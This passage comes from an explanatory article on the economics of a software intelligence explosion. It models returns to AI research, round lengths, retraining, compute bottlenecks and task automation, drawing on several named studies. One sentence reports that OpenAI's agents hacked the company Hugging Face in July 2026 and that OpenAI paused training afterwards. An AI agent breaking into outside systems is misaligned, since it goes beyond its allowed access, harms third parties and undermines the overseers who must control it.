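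Nobody knows whether *r* would fall in this way. It might stay high until software was within a factor of ten of the ceiling, which would make the explosion larger and its end more abrupt. It might also fall much earlier, perhaps because further gains required enormous experiments. The starting values also matter. When Davidson and Houlden begin the simulation before full automation, with a median *r* of 1.7 and a more distant ceiling, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%.

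### Why small errors change the outcome

A 10% error in *r* can change the forecast from a curve that flattens to one with a vertical asymptote, because the effect of *r* compounds with each doubling and the best estimates are so close to 1. Most forecasts degrade more gradually as their inputs get worse. If an economist overestimates yearly growth by 10% of its value, for example, the ten-year forecast will be somewhat too high.

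In Tadepalli's simulations across the plausible range of each input, a software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of cases. The model requires both a high enough return in efficiency and AI that takes over human research tasks quickly enough, and the return is the more limiting condition in 80% of cases. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest growth in efficiency, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that growth rate differ by a factor of ten, so for now the 49% mainly reflects poor measurement of software progress.

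The speed of progress depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio, *r*, so even an exact value of *r* would leave the speed uncertain. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. If *r* stays the same and λ is 0.6, as Davidson and Houlden assume, progress takes about three years to become ten times as fast.

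The equation may also fail at these speeds. Jones wrote it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, whereas in an explosion research labour would grow by factors of ten. The equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that it implies infinitely many researchers would make software infinitely good in five minutes. In practice, some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, and experiments take time to run.

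### More researchers or better ones

The equation counts researchers but has no separate term for how good they are, so it implies that enough copies of a weak AI can replace any strong one. Ho and Whitfill object that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. Tadepalli makes the same point about people. If the equation were right, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

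In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that was more useful. This is reasonable if the estimate of *r* is sound. But if past efficiency gains depended on hardware growth, the true *r* for fixed hardware is lower than estimated, and progress could fall short of his lower bound.

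The distinction affects when superintelligence would arrive. A million copies of an AI that only equals the best human experts would not be a superintelligence by the AI Futures Project's definition, however fast research was going. They might be one by Genewein and colleagues' definition, which counts cooperating copies as a single system. A forecaster using the AI Futures Project's definition must also assume how efficiency turns into ability.

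Davidson and Houlden use a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might provide a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more capable. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the gap between each of these AIs and the top human expert would be about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one. That would exceed the AI Futures Project's threshold of twice the gap, at least for AI research. In the worked example above, a millionfold gain from software alone takes 5.6 years if *r* is 1.2 and 21 years if it is 0.8.

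## How long each round of improvement takes

In the growth equation, each slight improvement in software immediately makes every AI researcher work slightly better, so the next improvement comes sooner. In practice, companies improve AI in rounds. They collect ideas, test them, build the good ones into a new system, and only then use that system for research. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one round the generation time, a term also used for animal populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

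An equation for growth can leave out delays if they are short enough. For example, when a microphone picks up a loudspeaker 30 metres away, the noise grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, which is short enough to ignore. Rounds of AI improvement can last months or years, and delays that long change the kinds of growth that are possible.

### Larger gains or shorter rounds

Suppose every round takes six months and the gains keep growing. The first round multiplies AI's capability by 2, and the next three multiply it by 4, 8 and then 16. After two years, capability is 1,024 times what it was at the start. If the pattern continues for five years, or ten rounds, that figure reaches about 36 million billion. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite at every date, because only a limited number of rounds can finish by then and each has a finite gain.

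Suppose each round adds one unit of capability, and the first round takes 6 months, but each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds fit into 12 months, so capability passes every finite level within a year, even though the hundredth round improves it by only about 1%.

Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total and that the gains add up to an infinite one. If rounds take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, for example, they shrink towards zero, but too slowly for the total to be finite. A thousand rounds take seven and a half years, and a million take about 14. No gain per round, however large, can produce an asymptote on this schedule.

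Doubling times are therefore a poor guide to whether an asymptote lies ahead. In the six-month example, capability doubles ten times during the tenth round, or about once every 18 days, and the doubling times keep getting shorter forever. An observer might mistake this pattern for the approach to an asymptote.

### The condition for an asymptote

Even without rounds, growth can be faster than exponential and have no asymptote, as with the doublings of 12, 6, 4, 3… months in the first section. Ord gives a condition that separates the two cases. Let *f*(*A*) be the speed at which capability improves when it has reached level *A*. The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed. Adding up these times from today's level, *A*₀, to infinity gives the date of the asymptote:

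*t*\* = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, capability has a vertical asymptote at *t*\*. If it is infinite, capability grows without limit but never becomes infinite in a finite time. Both cases require *f* to stay above zero, because otherwise progress stops. The table compares three cases that all start at *A* = 2.

| Speed of improvement, *f*(*A*) | Time taken by successive doublings | Total time to infinity |
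|---|---|---|
| *A* | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69, 0.69… | Infinite |
| *A* log *A* | 0.69, 0.41, 0.29, 0.22… | Infinite |
| *A*² | 0.25, 0.13, 0.06, 0.03… | 0.5 |

The middle row is Ord's counterexample to the idea that all faster-than-exponential growth leads to an asymptote. Capability in that row grows as a double exponential, squaring at regular intervals from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. It overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date.

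The growth equation in the previous section can't make doublings shorten as gradually as they do in the middle row, because it makes speed proportional to a power of *A*. Each doubling then takes a fixed multiple of the time the last one took, so if the doublings shorten at all, there is an asymptote. Someone who uses only this equation will therefore conclude that any growth faster than exponential must have an asymptote.

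A speed of exactly *A* log *A* would be something of a coincidence. It could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's output rises with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from each other. The inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured this form because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. But Ord concedes that growth could easily leave this narrow zone if ideas get harder to find or researchers duplicate each other's work. His stronger argument is that if each round of improvement takes a fixed time, a speed of *A*² also produces a double exponential. Double exponential growth is then a normal result of accelerating returns rather than a coincidence.

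The condition also partly answers Chalmers's worry that the argument might succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. Chess programs have improved at a steady rate in rating points and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, so whether growth is exponential depends on the scale. But an asymptote remains on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of something that grows without limit also grows without limit. However, some measures can become infinite without much happening. For example, the average time between mistakes of a certain kind becomes infinite when a system stops making them.

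### What fills a round

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the steps in building a better model. Researchers design an improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the ideas that work to a main training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest. The company must then test the finished model and decide whether to use it.

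AI can most easily shorten the thinking and the coding. At OpenAI, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) have become so good at fixing problems with research infrastructure that one support team has stopped holding office hours. They can also set up experiments faster, but how long an experiment runs depends partly on the chips available. People still set the priorities, choose which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

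Testing could even become slower as AI improves. Liu and colleagues warn that checking improvements may take more resources, and that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next. Safety problems also add unplanned delays. In July 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Two weeks is short compared with a training run of several months, but if a round took only a week, the same pause would last as long as two rounds.

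A company can deploy a software improvement in its own research department almost immediately. New hardware takes years, as Chan and colleagues point out, because it requires manufacturing chips and building data centres. Ord gives a range from decades, for a successor to today's chip-printing technology, to seconds, for changes to the "scaffold", the program that surrounds a model and manages its work. The fastest loops are also the most limited. A model that kept redesigning its own scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements, since the model itself would stay the same.

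### Retraining from scratch

Training is the hardest part of a round to avoid. A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, and if every round needed a full run, each would take at least that long. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

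When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good model in half the time. Forethought estimates that, leaving retraining aside, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. To halve the length of a whole round, the company must also halve the training run, which requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining has the largest effect in the fastest scenarios. In an extreme case where one doubling of efficiency was enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

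Forethought also built simple spreadsheet models, which gave much longer delays. The table shows the months from full automation of AI research until software efficiency becomes infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | Training run of 30 days at first | Training run of 100 days at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

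The two methods disagree because the spreadsheets begin with research already about ten times as fast as in 2025, while training runs are still long. In the theoretical calculation, companies have been shortening their training runs all along. The spreadsheets are therefore a better fit if AI takes over research suddenly, and the calculation is a better fit if it does so gradually.

Epoch AI found that the time leading language models spend in training had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and expected it to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027. Beyond that limit, a company would do better to wait and start a shorter run with better chips and algorithms. Faster software progress makes waiting more attractive, and repeating Epoch AI's calculation with software progress ten times as fast lowers the limit to about one month. This makes the 30-day column more realistic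 than the 100-day one, unless automation arrives unexpectedly in the middle of a long run.

Forethought thinks an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have shortened to about a month by then, or companies can make large improvements without retraining from scratch, for instance by giving an existing model further training or making it cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues also mention further training, but say it is unclear how far such methods can go.

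The spreadsheets reach infinity even with retraining because they treat it as continuous, with no minimum length for a round. A real training run must have some minimum length, but software might reach its own limits first. If companies use one in every six doublings of software efficiency to shorten training, a 100-day run still takes about ten days when software has become a million times as efficient, so a one-week minimum would not yet have made any difference.

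### What difference an asymptote makes in practice

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) add a delay to the growth equation. Research labour in their model depends on how good the software was some months earlier, because a company has to train and deploy a new system before that system can do research. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, removes the asymptote at any level of returns to research. The times below come from solving their equation with an *r* of about 1.4 and software that initially improves at a rate of one doubling every 4.5 months.

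| Delay | Time to 1,000 times | Time to 1 million times | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 months | 16.6 months | 16.7 months |
| 1 month | 23 months | 28 months | None |
| 3 months | 33 months | 43 months | None |

If software can improve at most a millionfold, the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, all three curves stop at the same height, and the three-month delay adds a little over two years to the time taken to reach it. That hardly affects a forecast of whether superintelligence will be mature by 2050.

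The delay matters much more to people who have to react while the explosion is happening. Going from a thousandfold to a millionfold takes about one month without a delay, five months with a one-month delay and more than ten with a three-month delay. The one-month figure isn't believable for a company whose training runs take three months, since the whole thousandfold gain would have to happen during a single run.

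The three-month row is probably too slow, though. A fixed delay leaves out a company's efforts to shorten its rounds, and the proof doesn't cover systems in which some improvements take effect at once, such as a more efficient way of running a model. Ord expects something in between, with rounds getting shorter until they reach a minimum, and growth settling into a very fast exponential before it flattens near a ceiling. He stresses that this could still be dangerous. If AI made progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of advances would arrive every year.

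Progress that comes in large steps is also harder to predict. In a version of the model without delays, Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random times. If each one makes software 1% better, the asymptote has a 90% chance of falling between 15.5 and 17.9 months after the start. If each one doubles software efficiency, the range widens to between 10 and 32 months.

Outsiders have little data on how long each round takes now or how fast that time is shrinking. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

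## Whether computing power limits the loop

Researchers seldom know in advance whether an idea for improving AI will work. They test it by training models, which takes chips. Better software could let a company run a thousand times as many AI researchers within a few years, while its stock of chips would grow far more slowly. If the stock of chips didn't grow at all, each researcher would have a thousandth of the computing power for experiments. If ideas also get harder to find, each new one may need more experiments than the last, and progress could slow no matter how many researchers there were.

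### How far thinking can replace experiments

The more research depends on experiments, the stronger this objection is. With more time to think, a researcher might design a better experiment or work out the answer without one. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. If σ is zero, the ratio is fixed, just as a bicycle maker needs two wheels for every frame. Economists call inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

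The usual production function with a constant σ is:

research effort = (γ × *E*^ρ + (1 − γ) × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*E* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays at 1, and labour rises from 1 to 100. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, and effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. If σ is 1, the formula divides by zero, so economists use its limit, the Cobb-Douglas function *E*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ). Effort then rises to the square root of 100, or 10.

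| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 25,000 | None |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into the growth equation and worked out when software would improve explosively on fixed compute. If σ is above 1, *r*, the return on research, must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by the weight of labour must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

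Limited computing power weakens the loop even in the Cobb-Douglas case. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give labour a third of the weight, which cuts their central estimates of *r* from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. The simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also holds experiment compute fixed, but reduces *r* by only a quarter to account for this. A two-thirds reduction would have lowered its final median from 1.2 to about 0.5.

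Nobody has a good measurement of σ for AI research, so early arguments borrowed figures from other industries. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that, with equal weights, that value would keep software progress below about six times its present speed, no matter how many researchers a company added or how clever they were. Across the full range of economists' estimates, the ceiling varies from about 2 to 100 times the present speed.

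Forethought doubts that studies of factories are a good guide. Most of them compare cases in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands. They measure the number of workers but not how clever or fast they are. They also tend to measure effects within a year or so, before a business has reorganised around its new mix of inputs. Estimates over longer periods are closer to the Cobb-Douglas case, and fast-thinking AI might reorganise its work within weeks.

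These are good reasons not to rely much on 0.7, but they don't establish a better number. Forethought gets its own range for σ, 0.83 to 1, largely by asking how fast progress could become with unlimited researchers. It considers a ceiling below ten times today's speed implausible, but that judgement assumes much of what the sceptics dispute. The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. If that weight is two-thirds, a σ of 0.83 gives a ceiling of about 8 times today's speed instead of 32.

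Forethought expects compute to make little difference within its range of assumptions until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But a 1,000-fold increase in labour is enough to show a difference if compute stays fixed and the two have equal weights. Research effort then rises 32-fold if σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 1, but only tenfold if it is 0.83. Forethought very tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

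### What companies spend on researchers and chips

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how much computing power and researchers' labour AI companies buy. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so how companies responded should show how easily one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, pay from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. Their only figure for research compute was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year.

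In the baseline version, research depends on the number of researchers and the raw amount of compute. As compute got cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. Companies behave this way when one input can replace the other. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

Their other version counts experiments about as large as the company's biggest training run. Those experiments have become more expensive, because training runs have grown faster than the price of compute has fallen. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when something they can't replace gets more expensive. The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing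 without extra experiments.

The two versions reach opposite conclusions from the same purchases because only one assumes that a useful experiment has to grow along with the models. In most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, one estimate stays above 1 and the other below it. With only the data since 2020, for instance, the estimates are 1.49 and −0.77. But when they calculate compute prices differently, the baseline estimate drops to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute complements in both versions.

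The sample is too small to settle the matter. Compute got cheaper and training runs got bigger over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. Assuming a fixed ratio of research to training compute is a particular problem for the version with large experiments, because it implies that the number of such experiments stayed constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio also conflicts with Denain and Wu's later finding that OpenAI spent far less on final training runs than on experiments and other research. An error of the same size in every year would not affect the result, but outsiders don't know the ratio in earlier years.

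*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

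### Getting more from the same chips

Experiment compute may be a less rigid limit than the production function implies, because better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then double together, so research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the condition for an explosion is again that *r* exceeds 1. Forethought thinks this undermines the original objection.

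If useful experiments must be as large as the best models, a company that uses its efficiency gains to build more capable models can run no more of these experiments than before. It could instead keep its models at the same ability and make them need less computing power, which would let it run ever more AI researchers of the same quality. But it would eventually have to train more capable models to reach superintelligence.

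Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer experiments of the largest size than it could ten years ago. This has not slowed software progress, which is good evidence against a σ near zero for full-sized experiments. It is weaker evidence that companies could manage without more chips, because the compute for experiments was growing throughout.

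Running chips closer to full capacity would help only a little. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that code using half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast this way.

Choosing experiments better may help more. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if a company's researchers were all as good as its best one rather than all average. AI agents don't yet sustain this kind of judgement. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. The returns to spending on human researchers declined much more slowly, though better agents may get further than these did.

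Testing ideas on small models and extrapolating would save the most computing power. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. This raises the limit once but doesn't remove it, because the tests would have to keep getting smaller relative to the largest models to keep up with a growing number of researchers.

Many useful ideas came from small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind the initial training of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible under either of two limits, the amount of computation used to train GPT-2 or eight modern AI chips. The inventors of the transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight older chips. A quarter of the 36 innovations needed almost no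 computation to test, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

However, Barnett counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea. That leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that the idea still helps in large models. Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the amount used also grew about 2.5-fold a year. Either new ideas needed larger experiments, or researchers used more computation because they had more chips.

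### Whether small results hold at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared a modern transformer with one that lacked several improvements made since 2017. The modern version's advantage stayed about the same as the models grew, so testing those improvements on small models would have shown roughly how much they helped the larger ones.

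A small test of the transformer would have understated its advantage over the older design, the LSTM, because that advantage grows with the size of the run, as the first section described. A researcher with few chips would have seen that the transformer was better, but not that it was by far the most important improvement of the decade. Gundlach and colleagues add that some ideas might make small models worse but large ones better.

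Extrapolation has also misled the whole field. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used fairly small models to work out how developers should divide compute between making a model larger and training it on more data. Their rule put too little into data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and data equally. Part of the error came from the small size of Kaplan's models, and the rest came from avoidable choices, such as leaving some of each model's parameters out of the count. Abundant AI researchers might catch such avoidable mistakes without more chips.

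### How much past progress depended on larger runs

Gundlach and colleagues mainly wanted to find out where past software progress came from. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. At that scale, everything they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, made training about 8 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for things they didn't test, such as better data, raises the total to about 76 times, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

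Most of the gap closes if some ideas become more valuable as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the scale of 2023's leading models.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at the scale of 2023 |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times |
| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Other improvements | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

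The first two changes depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the progress, measured in doublings. The transformer alone accounts for 72%, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* had put its share at about 20%.

Software efficiency improved much less for developers who didn't buy more chips. In runs of 10^16 operations, about a millionth the size of a leading run in 2023, software became only about 20 times as efficient over the whole period, doubling every two and a half years, compared with every 11 months at the largest scale.

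Growing training runs can even make software appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose developers train a larger version of the same transformer every year. Their software becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to the LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but a comparison with the previous year's transformer would show no improvement.

A loop on fixed hardware would lose this source of growth, which is another reason to expect *r* to be lower than the historical estimates. Ideas that help only in larger runs would be useless until the company had more chips, and its researchers might never discover them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which an AI's capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic quality. Better algorithms then help only until their quality matches the compute.

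But a company with fixed chips could still use any new idea that works at its present scale, which is now very large. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2023, a leading company could have gained the full 352-fold improvement at once with the chips it already had. The loop would be at risk of stalling only if few such ideas remained.

The evidence for scale dependence is also indirect. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to vastly larger runs. They didn't experiment with training data, and their study stops in 2023, before the reasoning models that rely heavily on reinforcement learning. But the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress even when the estimated difference in scaling between the LSTM and the transformer is 25% larger or smaller, so the broad finding doesn't depend on measuring that difference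 precisely.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason past ideas worked best in large runs. Researchers knew they would soon have more chips, so they had little reason to look for ideas suited to small runs. If a company told its AI to improve itself on the chips it already had, the AI might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories do. This is plausible, but no leading company has had to work with a fixed supply of chips for long, so there is no record of how quickly such methods would appear.

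Two of the paper's economists write in a note for the research organisation METR (2026) that the evidence for any one bottleneck, including experiments and training compute, is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Estimates that ignore these bottlenecks are still likely to be too high. Tadepalli's finding that an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations is one such estimate, because the model includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers.

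## Research tasks that AI cannot yet do

Even if a company had all the chips it wanted, the parts of research that only people can do could limit its progress, an example of what economists call a Baumol effect. Suppose a team spends ten weeks on a project, nine on coding and analysis and one on deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI did the coding and analysis instantly, the project would still take a week. The team could finish ten times as many projects in a year, but making the AI faster or cheaper would not raise that number further.

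The limit is looser if extra AI work can make up for a shortage of human work. For example, a team with almost unlimited analysis could test most of its ideas instead of choosing carefully among them.

### A ceiling for every share of tasks

Tadepalli adds this limit to the growth equation by dividing AI research into many tasks. In his model, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Doing a task better with the same compute counts as a gain in efficiency, because Tadepalli treats higher quality and lower compute use as interchangeable within a task.

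With unlimited AI labour, research capacity could rise to at most this multiple of what the human researchers achieve alone:

ceiling = 1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

α (alpha) is capability. σ is again an elasticity of substitution, but here it measures how easily extra work on one research task can replace work on another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, which makes the outer exponent about 2.56. If AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is 2^2.56, or about 6. If it can do 90% of them, the ceiling is 10^2.56, or about 370.

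In practice, the supply of chips limits AI labour. Tadepalli's formula gives the research capacities below, again as multiples of what the human team achieves alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 100 times the human team | AI labour 10,000 times the human team | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 68 | 315 | 367 |
| 99% | 101 | 7,800 | 134,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour adds less than 10% to research capacity. If AI labour stays at 100 times the human team, raising the share of tasks it can do from 90% to 99% adds only about 50% to capacity, because the same labour has to cover more tasks. An explosion therefore requires fast progress in both capability and efficiency, and the slower of the two limits the pace. In this model, progress can accelerate without limit even though people always keep some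 share of the work, as long as that share shrinks quickly enough.

Progress would speed up by less than research capacity grows, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, a 367-fold rise in capacity makes progress about 35 times as fast at first, and a sixfold rise makes it about three times as fast.

The ceilings also depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for AI research. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an economic model by Epoch AI and treats anything from 0 to 0.83 as plausible. At 0, every project needs fixed amounts of each kind of work, like the ten-week project above, and automating 90% of tasks raises capacity at most tenfold. At 0.83, automating the same share could raise capacity up to about 760,000-fold, a ceiling so high that it hardly limits capacity.

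### Whether both improve fast enough

Tadepalli measures progress in efficiency and in capability with a return like *r*, and both returns must be above 1 for an explosion.

He estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold, which gives the efficiency return of 1.07 reported earlier. His estimate of efficiency growth is a weighted average of four very different figures. Half the weight goes to the falling price of running open models that reach a given score on a science test, which alone would give a return of 1.36. A sixth goes to the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to help equally at every scale, which alone would give a return of about 0.1. Whether the return is above or below 1 therefore depends on how the sources are weighted.

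Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its research work into 378 categories, but it published only overall shares. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the task length at which AI succeeds half the time. He assumes AI can do every task up to that length and none beyond it, and estimates how working hours divide between short and long tasks. On his estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work, so if humans were doing 10% of the work, one doubling would cut their share to 4%.

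Some of the growth in time horizons came from larger training runs, which a self-improvement loop on fixed hardware couldn't repeat. After removing that growth, Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. At 3.45, each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the ceiling on research capacity about 11-fold.

This is less certain than it sounds. The 60% figure comes from just 15 tasks, which take people between four and 18.5 hours. Starting from one-hour tasks instead would lower the capability return to about 1.4. The tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which decisions about what to research usually lack. If the work left for people is hard because it has no clear answer, rather than because it takes long, AI's time horizon could keep doubling while the human share barely changes.

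In the 49% of Tadepalli's simulations that end in an explosion, the returns to efficiency and capability are both above 1. Efficiency alone improves too slowly in 37% of simulations, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. He stresses that 49% is a share of simulations, not the probability of an explosion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

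Tadepalli's biggest omission is experiment compute. He measures research effort mainly by staff. If he also counted experiment compute, effort would have grown about 3.2-fold a year, and the efficiency return would fall to 0.8. He includes that growth rate at the edge of his range, but even there, a shortage of experiments cannot slow down the AI researchers in his model.

Another omission could make the model too pessimistic. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would record only greater efficiency at that task, as if the company had hired more people of ordinary judgement. The model also always leaves some work to people, so it is unsuited to the case where AI does all the research.

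### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues look at how strong the feedback is now. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume a return on research of 1, which means progress slows unless research effort doubles each time software efficiency does. A gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two successive Anthropic models.

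The actual gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025, when it released its coding agent, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold labour uplift, which is about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold uplift. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Faster engineers also don't speed up the whole of research by the same factor.

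The economists conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself but is getting stronger, because recent gains in capability have helped researchers much more than early ones did. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Their conclusion is compatible with Tadepalli's result, because their conditions describe how much a better model helps today, while his describe where the loop leads as AI takes over more of the work.

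Even if AI's self-improvement began to accelerate, it might soon stall. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. Suppose half the cost of training goes on one process and half on another, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and making it a hundred times cheaper would still less than double the original efficiency. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples only up to a certain height. It clears the low branches quickly, and then people have to pick the rest until somebody builds a taller robot.

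*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* points out that companies would have intense economic incentives to aim innovation at whichever tasks were holding everything else up. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. But even with strong incentives, the methods that automated other tasks may not work on some of the remaining ones.

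Cunningham and colleagues also consider a scenario in which AI progress speeds up only in narrow abilities. AI might keep getting better at mathematics, coding and making algorithms more efficient without improving much at work whose results are hard to check. That could look like an intelligence explosion inside an AI company, but the resulting AI would be too narrow to count as a superintelligence.

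### Which tasks AI still fails

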